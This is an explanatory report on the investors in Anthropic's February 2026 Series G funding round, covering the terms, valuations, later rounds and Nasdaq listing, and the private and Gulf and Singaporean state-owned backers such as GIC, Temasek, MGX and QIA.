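# The investors in Anthropic's February 2026 Series G and the question of Gulf and Singaporean state money

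## The February 2026 round and what its investors bought

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that develops the Claude models and sells them mainly to businesses. On 12 February 2026 it announced that it had raised $30 billion in a funding round, called Series G, that valued the company at $380 billion. GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and Coatue, an American investment firm, led the round.

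In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also named five co-leads: D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Founders Fund, ICONIQ and MGX. The first four are private firms, and MGX is a state-owned investment company from Abu Dhabi. Anthropic then listed 30 "significant investors", followed by Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, bringing the total to 39. Most are typical of large technology deals, such as venture capital firms, hedge funds, banks and big asset managers like BlackRock and Fidelity. Four invest for governments: GIC, MGX, Singapore's Temasek and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA).

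The Stack's *Anthropic raises $30bn at $380bn valuation* ranks Series G as the second-largest private funding round ever, after the $40 billion that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised in March 2025. Anthropic attracted investors mostly through its revenue. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* puts the company's run-rate revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) at $14 billion, after it grew more than tenfold in each of the previous three years.

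### How a late private round works

A company whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange can raise money by creating new shares and selling them to investors it chooses. Each sale is called a round, and rounds are lettered in order, so Series G came after Series F and before Series H. Earlier shareholders keep their shares, but those shares become a smaller fraction of the total. This is called dilution.

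Investors in early rounds usually back a team and an idea. By a late round the company has customers and revenue, and investors pay far more for a similar stake. *Anthropic stock*, a data page from the private-share broker Forge, reports that investors paid about $446 million for roughly a tenth of Anthropic in May 2023, at $11.23 a share. In February 2026 most buyers paid $259.14 a share.

The lead investor in a round usually negotiates the price and main terms with the company, and the other investors then decide whether to join on those terms. Leads tend to invest large sums, though readers can't tell the amount from the title. "Co-lead" is a looser term that can refer to an investor that helped negotiate, committed a large sum, or was simply listed prominently in the press release.

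What these investors buy is normally preferred stock, meaning shares with contractual rights that ordinary (common) shares lack. Forge lists three such terms for Series G:

- a liquidation preference of one times the purchase price, "non-participating"
- a dividend of 6 per cent, "non-cumulative"
- conversion into common stock at one for one

The liquidation preference matters if somebody buys Anthropic or it winds up. Ignoring later dilution and everyone else's claims, a fund that paid $1 billion in Series G would have shares worth about $500 million as common stock if a buyer paid $190 billion for the company, half the Series G valuation. The preference would let the fund take its $1 billion back first. If the buyer paid $760 billion, the fund would do better to convert to common stock and collect about $2 billion. "Non-participating" means the fund must choose between taking its money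 back and converting. The dividend is weaker than it looks because it is non-cumulative. Anthropic owes a dividend only when the board declares one, and owes nothing later for a year without one.

These terms are mild by the standards of private investing. Forge shows the same preference and dividend for every Anthropic round back to Series C in 2023, so there is no sign that the February 2026 investors got economic protections that earlier investors lacked. Preferred shares ordinarily convert to common stock when a company lists on an exchange, which ends these protections.

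A state-owned investor is a fund or company that a government owns and that invests on its behalf. The money may come from currency reserves, oil and gas income, or the profits of earlier investments. In a funding round, such an investor buys the same kind of share as a hedge fund does, but its owner is a government, which might want something from an AI company other than a return.

### How much of the company $30 billion bought

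The $380 billion is a post-money valuation, which counts the new cash as part of what the company is worth. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026) puts it as the value "including the money raised". Take away the $30 billion and the company and its investors had agreed on $350 billion for Anthropic as it stood the day before. The new money's share of the whole is

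30 ÷ 380 ≈ 7.9 per cent,

a little under a twelfth. That covers everyone in the round together. An investor that supplied a third of the money, $10 billion, would have come away with about 2.6 per cent.

The $30 billion included a portion of the investments that Microsoft and Nvidia had already announced. Anthropic did not give the size of that portion, but it means the other 37 investors together put in less than $30 billion.

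Forge's share counts complicate the 7.9 per cent slightly. They divide Series G into four blocks:

| Block | Raised | Price per share | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-1 | $15.16 billion | $259.14 | 58.5 million |
| G-2 | $14.06 billion | $259.14 | 54.3 million |
| G-4 | $501 million | $233.22 | 2.1 million |
| G-3 | $278 million | $20.93 | 13.3 million |

These figures come from a broker, not the company, but they add up to almost exactly $30 billion, which is some reason to trust them. At $259.14 a share, a valuation of $380 billion implies about 1.47 billion shares in total. The four blocks come to 128 million shares, or 8.7 per cent of the total. Without the block priced at $20.93 a share, the percentage falls to 7.8.

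Forge does not identify who bought the shares priced at $20.93, a twelfth of the February price. But the same price appears in its entries for Series E, Series F and Series H, and $50.48, a price Amazon paid in November 2024, appears again in Series H. This looks much more like earlier backers using rights from older deals than a discount for newcomers. If so, the investors who paid the February price hold the smaller of the two percentages. The two differ by less than one percentage point, so 7.9 per cent remains a fair figure for what the round's money bought.

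### From Series F to the stock market

Series G was one of four large share sales in fifteen months. In September 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced Series F, led by ICONIQ, with GIC and QIA already among the investors. For Series H, in May 2026, Anthropic (2026) named GIC as a co-lead and listed MGX and Temasek among the other investors. It did not name QIA, but its list of "significant investors" may not be complete. The fourth sale was the listing on Nasdaq in New York, for which Anthropic (2026) published final figures on 20 November.

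Anthropic split each share into ten on 17 September 2026, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (东方财富网, 2026), so share prices from before and after the listing are not directly comparable. The last column below therefore shows Forge's prices for the private rounds divided by ten.

| Date | Sale | Amount raised | Valuation | Price per share after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | Series F | $13 billion | $183 billion | $14.10 |
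| 12 February 2026 | Series G | $30 billion | $380 billion | $25.91 |
| 28 May 2026 | Series H | $65 billion | $965 billion | $58.90 |
| 19 November 2026 | Nasdaq listing | $93.5 billion, plus $26.0 billion in a private placement | about $1.5 trillion | $83.00 |

The valuations of the private rounds are post-money. The valuation at the listing is "fully diluted", meaning that it counts shares that employees and others have a right to receive as well as existing shares. It comes from Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), which cites Axios. The Series H total includes $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier, including $5 billion from Amazon. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought shares in the private placement at the listing.

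Reports differ on how much the listing raised. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives $81.3 billion, already a record and more than the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The $93.5 billion figure includes the extra shares that the underwriting banks had an option to buy, all of which they bought. About $1.9 billion of that went to existing shareholders who sold shares, and the rest went to Anthropic.

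Strong demand pushed the offer price to $83, above the company's estimate. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of the prospectus that a company must file before it lists, still gave a range of $70 to $78 on 17 November. The shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day of trading, giving Anthropic a fully diluted value of just under $1.8 trillion, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

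A dollar invested at the main Series G price in February was worth about $3.20 at the listing price nine months later. The Series G investors' percentage stake shrank a little over that period because Anthropic kept issuing shares. By Forge's counts, their February shares made up roughly 7 per cent of the company at the listing, assuming none of them had sold. Investors that also bought in Series H would hold more.

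Anthropic's valuation doubled from Series F to Series G and more than doubled again by Series H, partly because revenue was growing even faster. Run-rate revenue rose from a little over $5 billion at Series F in September to $14 billion at Series G in February and $47 billion at Series H in May. The price investors paid therefore fell from about 37 times revenue to 27 times and then 21 times.

### What Anthropic did not disclose

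The largest omission in the February announcement is how much each investor paid. Anthropic gave only one total for the 39 investors it named. The order of the names reveals little about the amounts, because the co-leads and the 30 "significant investors" are each listed alphabetically. The one exception is at the top, where GIC comes before Coatue. This might mean that GIC invested more, or it might mean nothing.

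GIC did not supply the missing information. In its own release, GIC (2026) confirmed that it had led the round alongside Coatue and described its earlier stake in Series F as a "significant investment", but gave no figure for that stake. CNA's headline in November called GIC one of Anthropic's largest investors, which is consistent with its part in three successive rounds, but the headline gave no amount. The announcement gives even less information about MGX, QIA and Temasek.

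Anthropic also left out the terms. Its announcement has no share price, so the $259.14 and the details of the preferred stock come from Forge. Nor did the company give any information about:

- whether the new shares carry votes
- whether any investor gained a board seat, or the right to sit in on board meetings
- what internal information investors may see
- whether any of them signed a side letter, a private agreement that gives one investor rights the others lack

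Private companies rarely publish such terms, and their omission from a press release is not evidence of a special arrangement. But these terms would determine whether a shareholder can ask things of the company or can only wait for the share price to rise.

Forge's data splits most of the round into two blocks, G-1 and G-2, with the same price and economic rights, and gives no reason for the split. Companies sometimes divide a round this way so that only one block has votes. That explanation is a guess in this case, and the data does not show which investors bought which block.

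The four state-owned investors got shares that tripled in value, but people disagree about what else they got and whether Anthropic should have taken their money. Anthropic set out its position in July 2025, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff in an internal memo that Gulf investment would probably enrich "dictators" but was worth accepting if it stayed purely financial and gave investors no say over technology, data centres or policy. Critics reply that enriching such governments is itself harmful, and that a company hoping for more investment may defer to an investor with no formal rights. The debate in Washington is more strategic. It concerns whether Gulf capital in American AI companies ties the Gulf states to the United States or gives them some control over a technology that the United States would rather keep to itself.

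## The private investors, from Coatue to Founders Fund

Thirty-five of the 39 investors that Anthropic named in February 2026 are private. The table sorts all 39 by kind and by whether Anthropic had already named them in Series F, five months earlier.

| Kind | Also named in Series F | Not named in Series F | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge funds and crossover funds | Coatue (lead), Altimeter, D1 Capital Partners, Jane Street, XN | D. E. Shaw Ventures (co-lead), Dragoneer (co-lead), Alpha Wave Global, Appaloosa, Whale Rock Capital | 10 |
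| Venture capital and growth firms | ICONIQ (co-lead), General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Lightspeed Venture Partners | Founders Fund (co-lead), Accel, Addition, AMP PBC, Bessemer Venture Partners, Greenoaks, Menlo Ventures, NX1 Capital, Sequoia Capital | 13 |
| Asset managers and banks | Baillie Gifford, BlackRock, Fidelity, Goldman Sachs | JPMorganChase, Morgan Stanley Investment Management, Sands Capital | 7 |
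| Private equity firms | Blackstone, TPG | TowerBrook | 3 |
| Technology companies | none | Microsoft, Nvidia | 2 |
| State-owned investors | GIC (lead), QIA | MGX (co-lead), Temasek | 4 |
| All | 17 | 22 | 39 |

Some of these firms would fit in more than one row. A hedge fund mostly trades listed shares and other securities for institutions and wealthy people, while a crossover fund buys both listed and unlisted companies. Venture capital firms traditionally invest in young companies, though many now run "growth" funds that invest in companies as large as Anthropic. Private equity firms usually buy control of a company, but no investor took control of Anthropic in this round. Jane Street, a trading firm that mainly uses its own money, is in the first row because no other row fits it better.

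### Who came back and who was new

Anthropic named 22 investors in Series F, and 17 of them bought again in February at a price 84 per cent higher. The other five are General Atlantic, the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, WCM Investment Management and two arms of T. Rowe Price. They may still have invested in the February round, because Anthropic named only investors it considered significant. Both T. Rowe Price arms are on the list that Anthropic (2026) published for Series H in May.

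The February list is incomplete in other ways. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Anticipate Anthropic IPO* lists Tiger Global, a New York investment firm, as a Series G participant, although Anthropic did not name it. *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026) puts the number of Anthropic's smaller shareholders at roughly 270. Many bought through special-purpose vehicles, which are funds that pool money from several people to buy shares in one company.

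At least two of the 22 investors in the "not named" column, Menlo Ventures and Bessemer Venture Partners, were already shareholders. Forge lists both in Series E, in March 2025. Others may have bought shares privately from employees or early backers.

Many of the best-known venture capital firms invested in Anthropic at the same time as the hedge funds, although venture firms normally invest first and hedge funds last. More than 20 firms rejected the company's early pitch, according to the investor Anjney Midha in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Some dismissed it as a science project. Anthropic's first money came from people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good.

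Spark Capital, a venture firm, led a round in 2023, and by February 2026 the price was 23 times what its group had paid. Sequoia and Accel, two of Silicon Valley's most established firms, do not appear in Forge's investor lists for any round from Series C to Series F.

### Coatue

Coatue is a New York firm that Philippe Laffont founded as a hedge fund. It manages about $70 billion, according to Sourcery's *Thomas Laffont, Coatue* (2026). Most of that is institutional money, but Coatue also runs funds for wealthy individuals, and Anthropic is the largest holding in one of them.

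Coatue invested $250 million in Anthropic's Series F, $2.5 billion in Series G and $2 billion in Series H, according to Hedgeweek's *Coatue poised for multibillion-dollar gain from $10.5bn Anthropic stake*, which cites Bloomberg. The Series G investment was Coatue's largest in a private company at the time.

These figures give some idea of what it meant to lead this round. Coatue supplied a twelfth of the $30 billion, which bought it

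2.5 ÷ 380 ≈ 0.66 per cent

of Anthropic. At Forge's prices, the three purchases together come to about 148 million shares after the September split. If Coatue sold none of them, they were worth about $12.3 billion at the listing price, or 2.6 times what it had paid.

Sources disagree about when Coatue first invested. Philippe Laffont gives the date as 2025 in a statement included in Anthropic's February announcement, but Forge lists Coatue in the Series C round of May 2023. Laffont's date is more reliable. Forge's list for that round also includes FTX Ventures, which looks wrong because its parent, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had gone bankrupt six months earlier. Forge has probably merged investors from several rounds.

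Coatue's case for investing was mostly about growth. *Our Partnership with Anthropic*, by Laffont, Swisher and colleagues, compares the company with the big cloud businesses. (This Laffont is Thomas, who co-founded Coatue with his brother Philippe.) When those businesses had run-rate revenue of about $14 billion, they were growing 1.6-fold a year on average. Anthropic had grown about 14-fold at a similar size. Coatue also tracks the share of new code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, that comes from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. That share rose sharply in the autumn of 2025.

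Laffont and colleagues thought Anthropic could become a trillion-dollar company, and it passed that mark when it listed nine months later. Their post has nothing on safety beyond the word "reliable". It is also partly promotional, since Coatue profits if others share its opinion, as it acknowledges in its disclosure.

In *Our Continued Partnership with Anthropic*, a second post written for Series H, Laffont, Swisher and colleagues mention that the creator of Claude Code used to work at Coatue. They explain the new investment partly by customers' shift from AI that assists people to AI agents that carry out long tasks themselves.

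### ICONIQ

ICONIQ is a San Francisco firm that began by managing the personal wealth of technology founders, including Mark Zuckerberg. It now also runs investment funds that its wealth clients can put money into. Some of the money behind its Anthropic stake may therefore belong to people who made their fortunes at other technology companies.

ICONIQ led Series F, the first round in which Forge lists it, and then co-led Series G and Series H. When the firm first invested, in 2025, its *Partnering with Anthropic* called AI "the most consequential technology of this modern epoch". Its February post, *Deepening our Partnership with Anthropic*, says that Claude Code had reached $2.5 billion in run-rate revenue less than nine months after launch, and that ICONIQ's staff and portfolio companies were using it.

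ICONIQ emphasized responsibility more than Coatue did, though largely as a commercial advantage. It argued that businesses would adopt AI for their most important work only if they could trust it. This view is common among Anthropic's backers. It lets an investor support the company's safety work without expecting to give up profit, but it gives less indication of what the investor would do if safety became expensive.

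In a dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of Claude, including for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government moved to label the company a "supply-chain risk". Mathews reports that ICONIQ and Lightspeed contacted other investors to look for a solution. The six investors she interviewed were divided. J. D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but thought it had to be "realistic" about adversaries with fewer constraints. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the company had done the right thing even if it lost money. Neither runs one of the large funds that led the round, so their views are weak evidence of what those funds wanted.

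### D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer and Founders Fund

Much less is public about the other three private co-leads. Anthropic did not name any of them among its Series F investors, and its February announcement quotes only two investors, GIC and Coatue.

**D. E. Shaw Ventures** buys stakes in private technology companies for the D. E. Shaw group, a New York hedge fund manager. The computer scientist David E. Shaw founded the group in 1988, and it became known for trading with mathematical models. It manages money mainly for institutions. The ventures arm invested again in Series H.

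**Dragoneer** is a San Francisco crossover firm that Marc Stad founded in 2012. Forge also lists it as a Series H investor. Dragoneer has described its investors as endowments, foundations, family offices and sovereign wealth funds, which are state-owned. Some government money therefore probably reached Anthropic through Dragoneer, though the investor list would not show it.

The same could be true of other funds in the table, because private funds rarely publish who their investors are. An investor in a fund shares its profits, but normally has no say over the companies the fund invests in and does not become a shareholder in them. Counting only the four state-owned investors therefore understates the amount involved if the objection to state money is that it enriches certain governments, but the indirect money matters much less if the concern is influence over Anthropic.

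**Founders Fund** is a San Francisco venture capital firm that Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, started with two partners in 2005. It invests money from outside institutions and a good deal of its partners' own. Forge includes it, along with Coatue and FTX Ventures, in its doubtful list of investors in the 2023 Series C. Founders Fund may well have invested that early, but February 2026 is the safer date for its first investment.

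### Small stakes, with or without a title

Some firms far down Anthropic's alphabetical list of investors own more of the company than Coatue does. Menlo and Lightspeed each held about $25 billion of stock at the listing price, roughly twice Coatue's holding, and Bessemer held about $10 billion, according to CNBC figures cited in Dina (2026), *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*. None of the three led or co-led Series G. They had bought earlier, at lower prices and with more risk. Bessemer warned in its April 2024 investment memo that it could lose some or all of its money if Anthropic missed its targets.

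Even a $25 billion stake is only about 1.7 per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic and OpenAI share at least 95 investors* (2026), which summarises the New York Times article, puts the holdings of Menlo, Lightspeed and ICONIQ at 1 per cent or a little more. No hedge fund or venture capital firm owned as much as 5 per cent of Anthropic when it filed its prospectus, according to Institutional Investor.

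When earlier technology companies listed, a single venture firm could own more than a tenth of the shares. Accel owned 11.4 per cent of Facebook in 2012, and Benchmark owned 11 per cent of Uber in 2019. Each firm had a partner on the board. Facebook had raised $2.4 billion before its listing and Uber roughly $20 billion, while Anthropic had raised more than $130 billion by September 2026. Few venture firms could buy a tenth of a company that needed so much money. In 2024 Menlo had to set up a special-purpose vehicle to gather $750 million from many smaller investors.

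An investor's title in the February announcement is therefore poor evidence of how much of Anthropic it owns. This applies to MGX, a co-lead, as much as to Founders Fund.

### The less familiar names

AMP PBC is an investment company founded by Anjney Midha, an early backer of Anthropic and a former partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz. Like Anthropic, it is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

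XN, a New York investment firm founded by Gaurav Kapadia, invests in both listed and private companies. It is small compared with BlackRock or Fidelity, but it invested in Anthropic's Series F and Series G and then co-led Series H.

NX1 Capital is the most obscure name on the list. Anthropic did not describe it in February or in May, when NX1 invested again. The table groups it with the venture firms, but this is a guess.

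JPMorganChase invested through Growth Equity Partners, which buys stakes in fast-growing private companies, and through its Security and Resiliency Initiative. The initiative, a ten-year plan from October 2025, finances industries that the bank considers critical to American security and includes up to $10 billion of the bank's own money for buying stakes. The bank was therefore treating Anthropic as an asset to national security weeks before the Pentagon moved to call the company a supply-chain risk.

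Goldman Sachs invested through Growth Equity at Goldman Sachs Alternatives. The unit is part of the bank's asset management business, which invests for clients, according to a note below Goldman's copy of Anthropic's Series F announcement. It had put more than $13 billion into growing companies since 2003. Coatue put more than a third of that sum into Anthropic alone in nine months.

### Investors that also own rivals

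Venture capital firms used to back only one company in a new field. A partner often sat on the company's board, and if the firm had also invested in a rival, that partner would have known both companies' plans. Founders also wanted investors who would recommend them to customers and recruits without reservation.

AI investors mostly no longer follow that custom. At least 95 investors, including Sequoia, Founders Fund, Coatue and Altimeter, had invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI by September 2026, according to a PitchBook count in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some of them bought shares second-hand, so not all 95 negotiated with both companies.

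Sound Ventures, a firm run by the talent manager Guy Oseary, was one of the first to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It already owned part of OpenAI when it became interested in Anthropic in 2023, and it got permission from both chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, before investing.

By the time of Series G, much larger firms were also backing both OpenAI and Anthropic. The day before the round was announced, Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Sequoia and Altimeter were expected to join it. Sequoia had backed OpenAI since 2021. Altimeter, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, planned to put more than $200 million into Anthropic. Altimeter had also been listed as a Series F investor, so it was already backing both companies by September 2025.

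Coatue has continued to fund both Anthropic and OpenAI. Hedgeweek reports that Coatue joined OpenAI's latest round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Dragoneer is another large OpenAI investor.

Several Series G investors also own part of a third rival, Elon Musk's xAI. When xAI raised $6 billion in December 2024, it named BlackRock, Fidelity, Lightspeed, Morgan Stanley, Nvidia and Sequoia among the investors.

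The simplest explanation for funds backing both Anthropic and OpenAI is that they are afraid of missing out. Karan Mehandru of Madrona Venture Group told the New York Times that few large funds want to say "We missed both". The two companies also need more money than any group of loyal investors could easily supply, so they are in a weak position to demand loyalty.

How much harm this does depends on what the investors can learn. A fund with a stake of less than 1 per cent and no board seat probably sees little that would help a competitor, so the old objection is weaker. But Anthropic has not published which investors receive internal information. A fund that holds shares in both companies also has less reason to take Anthropic's side in a dispute with OpenAI, because it gains if AI companies do well in general and loses less if one overtakes the other.

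Thrive Capital, Josh Kushner's firm, has kept closer to the old custom. Torrence and Mascarenhas (2026) report in *Norms fading, investors make bets on AI rivalry* that it supports OpenAI over Anthropic. In 2024 Thrive created its own special-purpose vehicle to invest in OpenAI, so it stood to gain or lose a great deal on one company. Its absence from Series G fits that choice, though it is unclear whether Anthropic ever offered it shares.

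### Microsoft and Nvidia as shareholders and suppliers

Microsoft and Nvidia invested for different reasons from the funds. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. In the same deal, Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, running on Nvidia chips. The $30 billion Series G included part of the two companies' promised investment.

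Some of the money therefore returns to Microsoft, which buys shares in Anthropic and sells it computing. Anthropic agreed to spend six dollars on Azure for every dollar that Microsoft agreed to invest. Microsoft still loses money on its shares if Anthropic fails. But unlike Coatue, it can make money from selling Anthropic computing even if the share price never rises.

Nvidia's interests as a shareholder and as a supplier can conflict. If Anthropic paid less for chips, its profits would rise, which should benefit Nvidia as a shareholder, but Nvidia would earn less as a supplier. Its interest as a supplier is probably stronger, because its stake is small and would return little of any saving.

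Microsoft also sells access to Claude through Azure. Both companies own shares in OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, and have large contracts with it. This ties them more closely to OpenAI than a fund that only holds stock in Anthropic and OpenAI.

They bought more shares at the November listing, as part of the $26 billion private placement. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives amounts from the prospectus for three of the seven buyers: about $10 billion from Google, $2.5 billion from the chipmaker AMD and about $1 billion from Broadcom. That leaves roughly $12.5 billion for Microsoft, Nvidia, Micron and TSMC Partners together. The new shares are all Class N, with the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but no vote on general matters.

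Any hold the suppliers have over Anthropic comes mostly from their contracts. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September 2026. Supplier contracts set terms such as when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner notes that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

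Anthropic has some protection because it can use competing suppliers. It trains and runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and sells it through the three largest cloud services. Moving work between suppliers takes time and money, but one that made excessive demands would risk losing business to the others.

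## The state-owned investors from Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Qatar

Two state-owned investors from Singapore, GIC and Temasek, bought into the February 2026 round. So did MGX, from Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA). Qatar is a small gas-exporting country in the same region.

| Investor | Owner | Chair | Source of its money | First round in which Anthropic named it |
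|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIC | Singapore government | Lee Hsien Loong, former prime minister | Singapore's reserves | Series F |
| Temasek | Singapore's Minister for Finance | Teo Chee Hean, former security minister | Its own holdings and bonds | Series G |
| MGX | Founded by Mubadala and G42 | Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, national security adviser | Abu Dhabi and outside investors | Series G |
| QIA | State of Qatar | Sheikh Bandar bin Mohammed Al Thani, central bank governor | Gas and oil income | Series F |

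### GIC

The Singapore government set up GIC in 1981 to manage the country's foreign reserves, and owns all of it. The government appoints the board, but Singapore's president, whom voters elect partly to guard the reserves, must approve each appointment. Lee Hsien Loong, prime minister from 2004 to 2024, took over as chairman in 2011 from his father Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister. The current prime minister, Lawrence Wong, became deputy chairman in 2023.

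GIC invests reserves that belong to the Singapore government. The reserves come from decades of budget surpluses, land sales and government borrowing, including bonds sold to the national pension scheme. Each year the government may spend up to half of the long-term return it expects on them, so part of any profit on Anthropic ends up in Singapore's ordinary budget.

GIC's annual report gives its long-term return and broad mix of assets, but not the total amount it manages. The government argues that this figure would help speculators work out how much Singapore could spend defending its currency. Outside estimates are above $800 billion. GIC also does not publish the value of each private holding, so it is normal for the fund not to disclose the size of its Anthropic stake.

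Shortly before the round closed, Waya Media's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20bn Funding Round* said GIC, Coatue and ICONIQ were reportedly preparing to commit more than $1 billion each. Coatue invested $2.5 billion, so GIC may also have invested well over $1 billion.

GIC gave commercial reasons for investing. Choo Yong Cheen, its private equity chief, called Anthropic "the clear category leader in enterprise AI". Chris Emanuel, who runs its technology investments, pointed to the company's leadership and technical depth. GIC also said in its statement that more than 500 customers were spending over $1 million a year on Anthropic's products, up from about a dozen two years earlier, and that eight of the ten largest American companies were customers.

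GIC also described the purchase as an example of its "lifecycle investment approach", which means backing a company at successive stages of its growth. Consistent with that approach, it co-led Series H in May. GIC mentioned safety as one source of Anthropic's market position, much as ICONIQ did. It said nothing about Singapore's own plans for AI, but a government would be unlikely to reveal a strategic motive in a press release.

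### Temasek

People often confuse Temasek with GIC. GIC manages the government's money for a fee and invests nearly all of it abroad. Temasek owns its investments, many of which are in Singapore. The government created Temasek in 1974 to hold state shares in local businesses, and Temasek still has large stakes in Singapore Airlines, the bank DBS and the telephone company Singtel. Its only shareholder is the Minister for Finance, a legal body rather than the minister personally.

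Temasek funds new investments with dividends, sales of older holdings, bond issues and occasional capital injections from the government. Singapore's president must approve appointments to its board. Teo Chee Hean became chairman in October 2025, a few months after retiring from politics. He had been deputy prime minister, defence minister and, until 2025, coordinating minister for national security.

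Temasek discloses more than GIC. It publishes the value of its whole portfolio, S$434 billion (about $324 billion) in March 2025, along with summary accounts and its largest holdings. It can also face public scrutiny. After it lost $275 million in the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, members of parliament questioned Wong, then finance minister, and Temasek later cut the pay of the investment team and senior managers responsible.

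Less is known about how Temasek came to invest in Anthropic than about how GIC did. Anthropic did not list Temasek among the significant investors in Series F. Temasek might have held a smaller stake then, but its earliest investment that Anthropic has confirmed is from February 2026.

### MGX and Sheikh Tahnoon

Abu Dhabi began planning MGX in 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out, because it wanted a fund dedicated to AI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) puts MGX's target at more than $100 billion in assets under management. The firm launched in 2024. Its founding partners were Mubadala, a $385 billion fund owned by the Abu Dhabi government, and G42, an Abu Dhabi company that builds data centres and AI models.

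MGX's ownership is more complicated than that of the other three investors because G42 has private shareholders, including Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024. MGX has not published how its own shares are divided. "State-owned" is still a fair description, because Abu Dhabi created MGX, supplied much of its capital and put a senior official in charge.

That official is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. UAE Preferred, a website run by the UAE embassy in Washington, also lists him as chair of G42, the state holding company ADQ and the conglomerate IHC. He therefore chairs both MGX and one of its founders. News reports and researchers have linked him and G42 to surveillance of dissidents.

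Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, MGX's chief executive, runs the firm day to day. MGX announces its larger deals and publishes summaries of some board meetings, but it does not publish full financial accounts. Mubadala, which partly owns MGX, reports its own results every year.

Some of MGX's money comes from outside Abu Dhabi. Its first fund closed in mid-2026 at $49 billion, $4 billion above target, and had already invested in 14 companies, according to *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026). *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that the investors included sovereign funds from the region, pension funds from around the world and other large institutions. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) also reports interest from North America, Asia and Europe.

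It is unclear whether MGX's Anthropic shares are held in this fund or in an account that belongs to Abu Dhabi alone. If they are in the fund, foreign pensioners will share the profits, but MGX will still make the decisions.

The first publicly reported talks between MGX and Anthropic took place in October 2025, when Dario Amodei met the firm's representatives during a tour of the Middle East. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Held Funding Talks With MGX During Mideast Tour* (2025) described them as early talks about new capital. Series F had closed about a month before. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that by 10 February 2026, MGX was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic named MGX as a co-lead two days later.

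### Whether MGX already owned Anthropic shares

Sources conflict on whether MGX was a new shareholder in February. Waya Media listed only OpenAI and xAI among MGX's existing stakes in AI developers. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, called QIA the only known Middle Eastern backer of Anthropic before the round. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) also reports that MGX first invested in Series G. But Varghese writes that MGX "already held a stake" when it co-led the round. On 10 February, Bloomberg described MGX as "adding to its commitment" to Anthropic, which might mean that it already held a stake or might just be loose wording.

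Mubadala's 2024 investment in Anthropic probably explains the conflict. According to UAE Preferred's *MGX Co-Leads $30 Billion Anthropic Funding Round* (2026), MGX's purchase built on that investment. The page is promotional and makes at least one mistake, since it ranks the round behind a smaller one by xAI. But court filings in the FTX bankruptcy support its claim that Mubadala invested in 2024. FTX had bought Anthropic shares before it collapsed, and in March 2024 its administrators sold about $500 million of them to a Mubadala subsidiary, at $30 a share. Anthropic received none of that money and announced no round, so reporters could easily have missed the purchase.

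MGX's profits suggest that it now holds those shares, or at least counts them as its own. A spokesperson for MGX told Bloomberg that its stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, $97.17. Suppose that MGX had bought everything at the main Series G price, which was $25.91 after the share split. Each share would have gained $71.26, so MGX would have needed

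$20 billion ÷ $71.26 ≈ 281 million shares,

at a cost of about $7.3 billion. That is nearly three times what Coatue paid as a lead investor, and many times the sum that MGX was reportedly discussing. MGX also bought shares in Series H and at the listing, but those cost more and had gained less, so they make the gap harder to explain.

Mubadala's purchase fits MGX's reported profit much better. Its $500 million bought about 16.7 million shares, or 167 million after the split. At the same closing price, those shares had gained roughly $15.7 billion, more than three-quarters of that profit. This is an inference from prices, and MGX could instead have put far more into Series G than Bloomberg expected. But it agrees with the embassy's account and Varghese's.

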